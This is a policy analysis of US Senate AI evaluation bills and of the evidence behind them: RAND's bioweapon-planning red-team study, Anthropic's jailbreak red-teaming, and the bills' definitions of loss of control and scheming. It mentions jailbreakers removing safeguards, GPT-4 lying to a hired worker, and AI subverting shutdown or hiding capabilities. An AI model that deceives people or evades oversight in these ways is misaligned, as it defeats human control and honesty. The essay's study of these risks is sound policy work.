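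So he told the subcommittee that models could already help, and a few minutes later that his own organisation was still measuring whether they did, and how much. The two statements are compatible if "assisting" only means giving relevant information, which the MIT exercise had already shown models could do, at least for the early stages of a plan. Nobody had yet published a measurement showing that models left an attacker better off than a search engine would. In a paper from that June, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) called it "an open question" whether current models taught such topics better than search engines did. He thought they had the potential to, because a model can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and point out things the beginner didn't know to ask about.

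"Implementation" is the hardest part of Alstott's claim to support, because none of the published tests had involved anyone attempting biological work in a laboratory with a chatbot's help. His statement that the risk would grow as models improved was better supported.

Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagreed with Alstott about priorities at the same hearing. He said the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was "already extremely low", and he thought other measures, such as screening DNA orders, were probably more urgent than worrying about chatbots. If he was right, a model that lowers the barrier a little further adds less risk than Alstott feared. The senators' letter cites only Alstott from this hearing.

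Romney himself had described the right kind of evidence in his opening remarks when he mentioned a study comparing business consultants who had AI with consultants who didn't. The group with AI did better work in most cases, and he offered the study as an example of AI's benefits.

In his testimony, Alstott also recommended that the government require reports on large computing clusters, checks on customers and an independent assessment of frontier models before release, with unsafe models held back. All of these reappear in some form in the April framework. His written testimony suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations six weeks before President Biden's order adopted that figure. He also wanted assessments before and during training, as MIRI later did, but the senators did not take that up.

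### RAND's completed experiment

RAND announced the result of its comparative test on 25 January 2024, well before the senators sent their letter, in a newsletter titled *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (RAND, 2024). *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) is the full report.

The researchers formed 12 teams of three and suggested that each include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to working with language models. They wrote four fictional scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, another had the internet and a chatbot that the report calls LLM A, and another had the internet and LLM B. The report does not name the models, which dated from the summer of 2023.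 Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

Four biology experts then scored the plans on whether the science was feasible, and four security experts scored them on the operation. Both groups used a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which gives a plan with uneven scores a lower result than an ordinary average would. For example, a plan with scores of 1 and 9 gets 3 instead of 5.

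| | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both LLM groups together (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The teams with chatbots did slightly worse overall. A p-value of 0.64 means that if the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. The scorers did not consider any team's plan satisfactory.

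This was the first result in the discussion to include a proper comparison group, and it went against the idea that the models of 2023 made attackers much better at planning. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because 12 teams are very few. Based on the published figures, the gap would have needed to be roughly one point on the nine-point scale to be statistically significant. The results are compatible with chatbots improving a plan by up to about 0.8 of a point or making it worse by up to about 1.2. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the people in the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model, and wanted future studies to include more teams.

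Judging by the chat logs, LLM A may have failed to help because it refused so many detailed questions that its users mostly went back to searching the web. One team said that it "just saves time" and contained nothing that wasn't already in the literature. LLM A's result therefore partly reflects its safeguards, and somebody who removed them might have done better. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking what it told them, which may be why it didn't help either.

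One of the LLM B teams told the researchers that it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored the lowest of the 12. This is a reason for more caution about the MIT exercise, because that paper relied entirely on participants' own reports.

RAND also ran three extra teams. Two had a chatbot and consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. These people were the most like the non-experts in the senators' letter, and the chatbot didn't make them dangerous. But the researchers did not give a similar team the internet alone, so even here nobody can tell whether the chatbot helped a little, did nothing or hindered them.

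The remaining team consisted of people skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, and its plan got the highest score of all, 5.24. The circumstances make that score less alarming. The team started late, only four experts scored its plan, and the plan did not go through the joint discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the logs and the team's own account, the biological part of the plan came mainly from careful reading of published research, with little help from the chatbot.

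Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND had claimed too much when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, because the experiment had tested only planning. This is a fair criticism of the announcement. The report is more careful. It notes that laboratory work would probably be harder than planning, and that the study did not measure how far the models were from being useful. It also notes that only 36 of some 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. This record shows how hard such attacks have been so far, but it is less reassuring if language models might remove that difficulty.

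### OpenAI's trial, and the missing citation

OpenAI published a trial of its own in the same month. It divided 100 participants, half biology experts and half students, into a group with only the internet and a group that also had GPT-4. The GPT-4 users did slightly better on average at tasks related to creating a biological threat, but the difference was not statistically significant. This reassuring result would deserve less weight if it came only from a developer, but RAND, which had no product to defend, also found no clear benefit.

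The letter the senators sent on 16 April includes neither result. The omission of RAND's result is stranger, because the senators cited RAND's interim report. Their note gives 18 December 2023 as the date someone last visited the report's web page, about five weeks before RAND announced the final version. Many of the other notes have dates in February 2024, when the final version was already out. Somebody probably wrote the RAND note in December and never went back to it.

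The senators' failure to cite the completed study was an honest oversight, but it left the letter's readers badly informed. The interim report had left open whether chatbots gave attackers more than the internet did, and Mouton and colleagues had since tried to answer that question in the completed study. The senators could have cited that study without changing their main sentence, because it also recorded what the researchers called "unfortunate outputs" from the models. The researchers added that these outputs generally mirrored information readily available on the internet.

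### "These rules are for future models"

The sponsors could reply that these findings don't apply to their proposal, which concerned models that nobody had built yet. The letter says that models "could one day" help terrorists, and Alstott had described the 10^26 threshold as several times larger than any system made before September 2023. The chatbots in RAND's experiment dated from that summer, so they presumably fell below it. Finding that they gave no clear help doesn't show that a much larger model would be harmless.

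This is a good reply, but it applies equally to the evidence on the other side, since the MIT exercise, the Carnegie Mellon test and Korda's conversation also involved models from 2023. The sponsors needed evidence of a trend, such as rising scores on the same test across successive generations of models. The letter contains no such evidence. Its case about the future rests on forecasts by people such as Stevens and Alstott, and on the reasonable guess that a technology improving this fast would also improve at biology.

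Later evidence supports that guess better than the studies of early 2024 did. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by the research group GovAI, describes marked improvement across several biology benchmarks, though it adds that what the scores mean for actual risk "remains unclear". RAND itself was calling for more controls by August 2026, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). RAND's nine proposed measures include protecting biological tools and datasets and making weapons materials harder to get, so Murdick's argument for acting outside the AI companies still has support too. The experiments described here are too old to use in judging models on sale today.

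The weak results of January 2024 also weaken the case for a testing law less than they might seem to, because there would be little point in testing models if everyone already knew whether they were dangerous. Mouton and colleagues likewise called it "prudent to monitor" later models. Their result weakens the case for the licence in the April framework much more, because Congress would want firmer evidence of danger before imposing a licence than before requiring tests.

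S. 5616 dropped the licence, and the baseline comparison in its take-home test resembles RAND's comparison of teams with and without chatbots. The sponsors were therefore asking developers for stronger evidence than they themselves had offered in their letter. That seems right for a test that could stop a product, but the evidence would have been expensive to gather. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of teams, so an experiment like RAND's would need about four times as many teams to detect a difference of half a point instead of a full point. That means 48 teams, or 144 people working up to 80 hours each, to test planning for one of the five risks.

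### What the bill kept

When the sponsors turned the letter into the findings of S. 5616, they kept its references to the agencies and the hearing but cut every study, along with the warnings from Wray, the Department of Homeland Security and the British government. They did not add the January results. Findings are usually short and seldom have footnotes, which could explain much of this.

The U.S. Senate text of the bill leaves out the studies and some of the letter's qualifications. The senators had written in April that models could one day help terrorists or hostile states "in a worst-case scenario", and the bill repeats the sentence without those words. It also omits the letter's concession that much of the dangerous information is already online. It adds radiological weapons to the list of weapons that the agencies had warned about, but names the same agencies. One of the bill's findings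 still cites "academia", but the bill identifies no academic work.

The hearing is therefore the only specific event behind the findings. The bill describes it as having "heard testimony" that advanced models could assist in creating extreme national security risks, and that the government might lack the authority to respond. This description is accurate but milder than what Alstott said about existing models.

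## The 2025 bill: compulsory testing to guide later regulation

In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed S. 2938, which is based on the premise that Congress lacks the data to write permanent rules for advanced AI. The bill would require developers to take part in federal testing first, and Congress would then design the rules from the results. One purpose listed in the Senate text is to put regulatory decisions "on the basis of empirical testing". This position is easier to defend than that of the sponsors of S. 5616, who wanted a federal veto over releases before anybody had measured much uplift.

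This argument doesn't need proof that present models are dangerous, because Congress could write light rules or none if the tests found little to worry about. Still, Blumenthal, one of the sponsors, accused companies of having "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public", as quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. The bill would also regulate from the start, because a developer that stayed out of the programme could not release its models. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, called this a "de facto regulatory scheme" and predicted that active regulation would follow.

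### From enactment to expiry

The bill would give the Energy Secretary 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Participation would be compulsory for anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the model is for use in interstate or foreign commerce. That could cover many more companies than the few that train such models, because a start-up that downloaded a model's weights and retrained it heavily would also count as a developer. The bill does not define "substantially" and has no exemption for small firms.

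Developers would have to give the Secretary any materials the programme needed, on request. These could include the model's code, training data and weights, and details of how the developer built and trained it. With the weights, officials could run the model themselves and remove its safeguards to see what it could do without them. Under S. 5616, officials would mostly have read test results that the developer sent them. But a government office would hold copies of the industry's most valuable files, and the 2025 bill has no rules for protecting them.

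The programme would offer classified tests. Its red teams would need "expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors" and methods at least as good as the *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that officials expected in the real world. Where feasible, the programme would also arrange assessments by outside organisations and "blind" evaluations, presumably meaning that the evaluators would not know whose model they were testing. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures.

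The public might learn very little from the testing program. The test reports would go to the developers and the Secretary's recommendations to Congress, and the bill does not require anyone to publish either. Yet a release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), promised "real transparency", and Blumenthal spoke of giving the public the information it needed.

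The first set of recommendations, a plan for permanent federal oversight, would be due within 360 days of enactment, with updates at least once a year. It would have to cover standards, certification, licensing, the monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and any need for a new agency or more money.

The plan would also have to assess whether models might approach *artificial superintelligence*. The bill defines this as AI that has, or could easily acquire, three characteristics: it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. If such a system seemed likely, the programme would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". The bill only calls for proposals, so Congress would have to pass another law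 before the government could carry out most of them.

The schedule makes it hard to base regulation on data. If the Energy Department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have 270 days left to hire red teams, design the tests, run them and turn the results into a proposal for licensing. Teams in RAND's experiment had seven weeks just to write attack plans for one kind of weapon. The department's first proposal would therefore probably rely on expert opinion and on whatever tests the developers had already run. The annual updates would serve the bill's aim better, because by the third or fourth year officials could compare several generations of models on the same tests, which would provide the evidence of a trend that the April 2024 letter lacked.

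The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the duty to participate has no end date. The ban on releasing models without participating would therefore remain in law after the programme ended. The duty would also apply from enactment, up to 90 days before the programme existed. Courts would probably not fine a company for failing to join a programme that did not exist, but the sponsors could have avoided each problem by adding a sentence to the bill.

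### A ban with no pass mark

The bill would forbid anyone to deploy a covered model unless they participate in the programme and supply the materials requested. Neither duty depends on the test results. If the red team got a model to produce complete instructions for a nerve agent, the programme would describe this in its report, but the developer could still release the model without breaking this law.

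The bill contains no safety criteria and no requirement for government clearance, but Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that fines would run while it operated without "government clearance". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* was more accurate, reporting that developers could not deploy "until complying with its requirements". Models already on sale would also need to comply if they were above the threshold, because "deploy" includes continuing to provide access, although FedScoop described the duty as applying to new technology.

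An unfavorable report might still influence a release, because a company that ignored an official warning would have a weaker defense if somebody later sued it. But the tests would be classified, so an injured person might never learn of the warning.

The bill also doesn't define "participate", although the ban depends on it. The word might mean only enrolling and answering requests, in which case a developer could release a model while the tests were still running. Or it might mean completing the tests. The bill sets no time limit for testing, so a slow department could then hold a model back indefinitely.

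Repeated demands for information could have the same effect, because a developer with an unanswered request would arguably be out of compliance and unable to release its model. The bill has so few rules about what the Secretary must do with a particular model that a Secretary who disliked a company could block its releases this way without meeting any standard of evidence. A Secretary who disliked the law could instead request nothing and test very little.

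The bill gives developers no appeal either. They could probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review federal agencies' actions and delays, but a lawsuit would be slow in an industry where a leading model can become outdated within months. S. 5616 includes both a review deadline and an appeal.

S. 2938 provides no new funding, as the *Review* post also noted, which makes the missing deadline more serious. The Energy Department would have to take staff and computing time from other work or wait for Congress to appropriate money. People who can attack a frontier model as skilfully as a "sophisticated malicious actor" are scarce, and AI companies pay them well. An unfunded office might test only one or two models a year, and companies waiting for a test would have no way to speed it up.

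### What would count as an incident

The programme's first task would be to collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss-of-control scenarios, scheming behaviour, risks of weaponization by an adversary of the US government, threats to critical infrastructure, "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", and attempts at any of these.

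Laboratory tests suit some of these risks much better than others. A red team can check whether a model finds flaws in the software that runs a power station, but not whether it will erode labour markets, because that depends on how many employers buy it and what they do with it. The labour clause is also badly drafted. It joins its three harms with "and", so read literally it would not cover a model that destroyed millions of jobs without harming civil liberties or competition. The sponsors surely meant any of the three.

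The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" has more serious problems. It covers an AI system that does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by its designers or operators;
- deviates from rules they have set;
- alters its operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond the scope they intended;
- pursues goals different from the ones they intended;
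- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last clause mentions harm, and the first, if read literally, would cover ordinary errors. If an operator asked a model for a 200-word summary and got 260 words, for example, the model would have behaved contrary to its instruction. That would count as a loss-of-control scenario and therefore as an adverse AI incident, the same legal category as a model disabling its own off switch.

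A court might interpret the definition more narrowly. Judges often read an item in a list in light of the items around it, and "otherwise" in the last clause could suggest that the sponsors considered all seven items harmful to humanity. But if they had wanted to require harm for every item, they could have put that condition at the top of the list.

A broad definition of "adverse incident" would make the data less useful, though it would not expose developers to more fines, because the bill doesn't penalize incidents or require anyone to report them. If a model ignores part of an instruction in 1% of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one "incident" in 500 tasks is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. A model ten times more reliable would reach the same figure after 5,000 tasks, which a popular model could handle in minutes. Officials who applied the definition as written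 would have to report that nearly every model was almost certain to cause an adverse incident, and Congress would learn nothing about which models to worry about.

The Energy Department could avoid this by reporting each kind of incident separately and grading its severity. The bill would allow that, and its requirements for the 360-day plan are a step towards it because they include trends in more specific behaviours, such as self-replication, scheming and the automation of AI development.

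The bill defines "scheming behavior" more narrowly, as behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. The word "to" implies a purpose, so a model that gave a wrong answer by mistake would not be scheming. Testers would have to infer the purpose from what the model wrote and did, and they could easily disagree.

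The definition may even be too narrow in one respect, since it covers only the deception of designers and operators. GPT-4 falsely told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, but the worker neither designed nor operated the model, so this well-known example of deception would apparently not be scheming under S. 2938.

### The same violation under both bills

The two main bills would punish the same conduct differently. If a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, and offered it to the public for 30 days, S. 5616 would punish it for skipping the government-written evaluation and failing to notify the Under Secretary, while S. 2938 would punish it for never joining the programme.

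| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the compute threshold? | Yes | Yes |
| Daily fine | Up to $1 million | At least $1 million |
| Fine for 30 days | At most $30 million | At least $30 million |
| Prison | Apparently none, because officials had not prohibited the model | None |
| If the developer had complied and the model tested badly | The Under Secretary could prohibit its release | Officials would have no express power to stop it |
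| Time limit for officials | 90 days for a review | None |
| Appeal | To the Commerce Secretary | None |
| New money | $50 million authorised | None |

The most that the developer could be fined under S. 5616 is $30 million, which is also the least it could be fined under S. 2938. The fine under S. 2938 could be much higher. The duty to participate does not depend on release, so a developer that had ignored the programme for 60 days before release would have been in violation for 90 days and would owe at least $90 million. S. 2938 sets no maximum fine, and it does not specify who would impose the fine or what would justify going above the minimum.

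Whether a $30 million fine would deter a developer depends on the company. For a hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, the fine would equal roughly 13 hours of revenue, or 1.8% of its revenue over the 30 days. The company might well decide to pay if the alternative was to let a competitor release first. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year would lose about 73% of its revenue for the same period.

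A minimum fine of this size is therefore harshest on small firms, such as a start-up that retrains somebody else's model. S. 5616 would let officials reduce the fine for a small firm but not increase it for a very large one. Under S. 2938, a court could not go below the minimum for a small firm, but it could go far enough above it to hurt even the largest developer. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would have dealt with both problems.

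### Supporters' views of the bill

MIRI had criticized the 2024 framework for considering only deliberate misuse. S. 2938 largely met that objection by including loss of control and scheming. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post giving its author's personal views, welcomed the bill as "an exciting step" and approved of the attention to superintelligence and the willingness to consider even nationalisation.

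The post also said developers would have to disclose "essentially all information" about a model before deploying it. That overstates the duty, because developers would have to supply only what the Secretary requested.

MIRI's author wanted two additions. The first would require the permanent plan to cover how the United States could be assured that nobody abroad was building superintelligence unsafely, probably through international agreements. This would be easy to add, since the bill already lists what the plan must contain. The second, close to what MIRI had asked for in 2024, was disclosure before training begins and before a company uses a model internally.

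On that second point, the bill goes slightly further than the post suggests. A covered developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", and the duty to supply information applies whether or not the developer releases anything. So the Secretary could probably ask about a model still in training or in internal use. But she would have to know that it existed, and the bill does not require developers to tell her. The ban would cover only access outside the company.

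The post also supported the bill because it would set a precedent for imposing costs on AI developers, "even small ones". Opponents could cite the same precedent as a reason to vote against the bill. The disagreement is partly about the law that might follow, so the contents of the 360-day plan matter more than the fines.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also supported the bill. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who called the bill a "serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails". Carson argued that if developers were right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needed to get serious about oversight. This conditional argument fits a data-gathering bill well, because Carson did not have to show that the developers were right.

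By September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted more than S. 2938 would provide. In a letter to Senate leaders, the group and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, called for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government and compulsory independent evaluations before companies deployed models internally or externally (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The bill would provide federal tests, and outside assessments where feasible, but it would set no safety standard and would let companies use models internally before they were tested.

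### Title VI of Senator Blackburn's draft

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, became a cosponsor of S. 2938 in March 2026. That year she also included its programme in a far larger draft Senate bill, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*. The initials of its full title spell "TRUMP AMERICA AI". Title VI of the draft is S. 2938 almost word for word, and the other 16 titles cover subjects from children's safety online to copyright.

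Title VI has the same threshold, minimum fine, 90-day and 360-day deadlines, and seven-year duration. It repeats the definitions of an adverse incident, loss of control and scheming, and keeps the reference to nationalisation. It therefore has the same drafting problems, including the undefined term "participate" and the clause that covers ordinary errors.

Blackburn made two changes to the text. She replaced the bill's own definition of artificial intelligence with the one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which probably makes little difference because coverage depends on the compute threshold. She also removed the sense of Congress and the statement of purposes. These have little legal force, but the statement of purposes contains the sponsors' argument for testing first and regulating afterwards.

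That argument would not have fit her draft, which would regulate immediately. Title VII, for example, would let people sue the developers of AI products that injured them. It would also treat a product as defective if it failed to comply with an applicable product safety statute, at least for the risks the statute was meant to reduce. If a court decided that Title VI was such a statute, a developer that skipped the programme would find it harder to defend itself against an injured customer. For a large company, that could be a stronger reason to participate than the fine. Participating would not make a developer immune from liability, because a court could still find a compliant product defective.

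### Status in December 2026

Blackburn was the bill's first cosponsor on the Commerce Committee. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said that as a subcommittee chair she might have enough influence to get it considered, but predicted opposition from the industry. In June 2026 she was still the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members, according to LegisLetter.

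The sponsors tried again in September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken publicly about existential risk. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders asking for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. But Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election.

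The bill appears to have no companion in the House. Solender mentions other House proposals instead, including a "kill switch" bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, and the Frontier Act championed by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte.

Hawley then took another approach, announcing a bill with Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that Hawley had previewed the bill at a hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on 30 September. This may be the hearing that The Lobby News lists under S. 2938. A liability law could operate alongside compulsory testing, but it would not have to wait for a federal programme to collect data.

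By December 2026 there was no sign that the Commerce Committee had voted on S. 2938. The outgoing Congress had made "no major push" for AI safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The election gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, including 56 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Blumenthal would then be in the majority and Hawley in the minority, and either could reintroduce the bill.

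They would face more competition than in 2025. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) is a survey published in November by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Its section on frontier model safety discusses the Frontier Act, the kill-switch bill and a proposed ban on superintelligence, but not S. 2938.

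## What Hawley and Blumenthal cited

S. 2938 contains no findings, so the evidence behind it has to be found in its sponsors' earlier work, starting in 2023. That year Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They had different worries about AI. Hawley was circulating five principles for legislation, focused on guardrails for companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Blumenthal talked more about machines that nobody could switch off.

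### What Amodei told the subcommittee

On 25 July 2023 the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). All three warned of serious danger, but in their spoken testimony only Amodei reported a study of existing models.

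Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI systems could fill in certain steps in making a biological weapon. Amodei said these steps require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, which helps keep everyone safe. He said AI systems could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

Amodei then said that if progress continued, there was a "substantial risk" that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years (roughly mid-2025 to mid-2026), unless developers added safeguards. When Hawley asked for recommendations at the end of the hearing, Amodei said he would target 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

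Amodei explained the basis for this in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). The number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was roughly doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply to about 6 to 20 times a year, or from around 30 times over two years at the low end to 8,000 times over three years at the high end. The calculation doesn't show how much better at biology a model gets when its training grows 30 times. Amodei had good grounds for predicting much more powerful models, but his prediction about weapons depended on a further judgment, which he based on the biology study.

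### What Anthropic published about the study

A day after the hearing, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the model. They used a special interface without the monitoring used on Anthropic's public product, and learned to jailbreak the model. For comparison, one three-person team in RAND's later experiment could spend 240 hours on a single attack plan.

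The model sometimes produced accurate and detailed answers at an expert's level, though this was infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas tested. Larger models did better, a trend that the senators behind S. 5616 needed for their argument but didn't cite. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work and let him do things he couldn't do with the internet alone. It added that both effects were "likely small today" but growing relatively fast.

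This was better evidence than the MIT classroom exercise in one respect, because the people questioning the model could tell whether its answers were right. But like the exercise, it didn't compare the model with a search engine. Anthropic listed that comparison as a "very important experiment" for the future. So when Amodei told senators that the relevant knowledge wasn't on Google, he was relaying experts' judgment.

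Anthropic said it had developed quantitative tests, but it published no figures. It also withheld the tasks, the number of experts and the areas where the model did well, describing the details as "highly sensitive". Some of that secrecy is easy to defend, since a list of the steps where a model helps would be useful to an attacker. It's harder to see why Anthropic couldn't publish overall scores, as RAND did six months later by using fictional scenarios and leaving the models unnamed.

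Amodei offered any senator a private briefing and said that officials Anthropic had already briefed found the results "disquieting". None of the three senators who questioned him at the hearing asked for the numbers. The public had only Anthropic's summary of its own unpublished study and Amodei's account of how officials had reacted to it.

Anthropic's tests now allow a limited check of Amodei's forecast. *Strategic Warning for AI Risk*, published by the company, describes a small controlled study in which novices using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, did somewhat better than participants without a model. Even the best plan written with the model's help contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a larger effect for its next major model, Claude Opus 4, whose users' plans scored about two and a half times as high as those of people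 with only the internet. The company tightened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give an attacker serious help.

Amodei was therefore right about the direction, and roughly right about when developers would have to start worrying. These trials did not show a model filling in "all the missing pieces". Because they tested planning and knowledge, they also did not show how much a novice would achieve in a laboratory.

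### What the senators made of it

Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony beforehand, went further than the witnesses. "It's not even the future. It's here and now," he said in his opening statement, although Amodei's main warning was about models two or three years away. Later he told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio replied that it could take a few years or a couple of decades. Amodei thought truly autonomous models would arrive later than the biological risk, though perhaps not much later.

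Blumenthal also brought up red-teaming for self-replication, which Anthropic had described in its *model card* for Claude, an early form of system card. He noted that OpenAI had done similar work and told Amodei, "So, apparently you share the concern that these systems may get out of control." He treated the decision to run a test as evidence of danger and didn't mention the result. Running a test may show that a company is worried, but the result matters more. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 reported that the versions tested were ineffective at replicating themselves in preliminary experiments.

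Blumenthal also asked about AutoGPT, a program that used chatbots to take actions on the internet. Amodei said that such systems were not yet very effective and that he saw no particularly high danger from them, though they might be "a taste of the future".

Blumenthal learned more from the biology study when he asked about its method. Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts, while another company had apparently used graduate students for the same work. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a lot of expertise but thought it mattered more that officials could change the tests as they learned which ones worked. S. 2938 later required red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors". This is close to Blumenthal's proposal, although neither sponsor has publicly connected the two.

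Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan and the treatment of contract workers, but not about the biology study. He submitted the only document that either senator added to the record, a *Wall Street Journal* article about workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. He read out their average pay, between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour.

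Hawley already preferred lawsuits as the remedy. He and Blumenthal had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would stop AI companies from using the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Hawley said of Americans' rights that "if they can't get into court to enforce them, they don't mean anything".

### A framework for licensing

In September 2023 the two senators published a one-page framework for a broader law. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk settings such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting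 adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants.

Amodei's study alone does not explain the licensing proposal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested licences to the same subcommittee in May, and Blumenthal listed a licensing regime among his own proposals at the July hearing before any witness spoke. Among the July witnesses, it was Bengio who called for licences, with Russell's support.

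Amodei's recommendation was stricter in one way, because he wanted new models to have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. Under the framework, a company would need a testing programme to keep its licence, but the licence did not depend on the results for a particular model. The senators may have intended to add that later, since the framework was only an outline.

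The framework leaves out the biological risk. Its section on national security is about export controls and sanctions, and the harms it would directly prohibit are sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and election interference. Blumenthal had used "safety brakes" at the hearing to mean a way of shutting down a runaway AI system, but in the framework the term covers telling people when AI is making decisions about them and giving them a right to human review.

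The senators' 2023 framework named only one model, GPT-4, as an example of a model whose developer would need a licence. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is a fifth of the threshold in the senators' 2025 bill, S. 2938, so the bill would not cover GPT-4.

When Blumenthal presented the framework to the subcommittee on 12 September, he argued that general safety laws had not removed the need for specific rules on cars and medical devices, and that Congress had acted too late on social media. He also described "a deep appetite, indeed a hunger" for guardrails, based on what he had heard from industry. His statement, which his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, did not cite any test of a model, including the study that Amodei had described seven weeks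 earlier.

Those comparisons are a fair argument for having some law, but they can't settle whether it should include licensing. Congress regulates cars heavily without licensing each new model, while drugs need approval before sale. The choice between those approaches depends on how dangerous the product is and how well anyone can test it. Amodei had warned the senators that the science of testing AI models was immature, and that without funding for measurement the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". The 2025 bill, with its federal testing programme and no licence for the time being, fits that warning better than the framework did.

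### The launch of S. 2938

In September 2024 the subcommittee held another hearing, whose witnesses included Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher, and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025.

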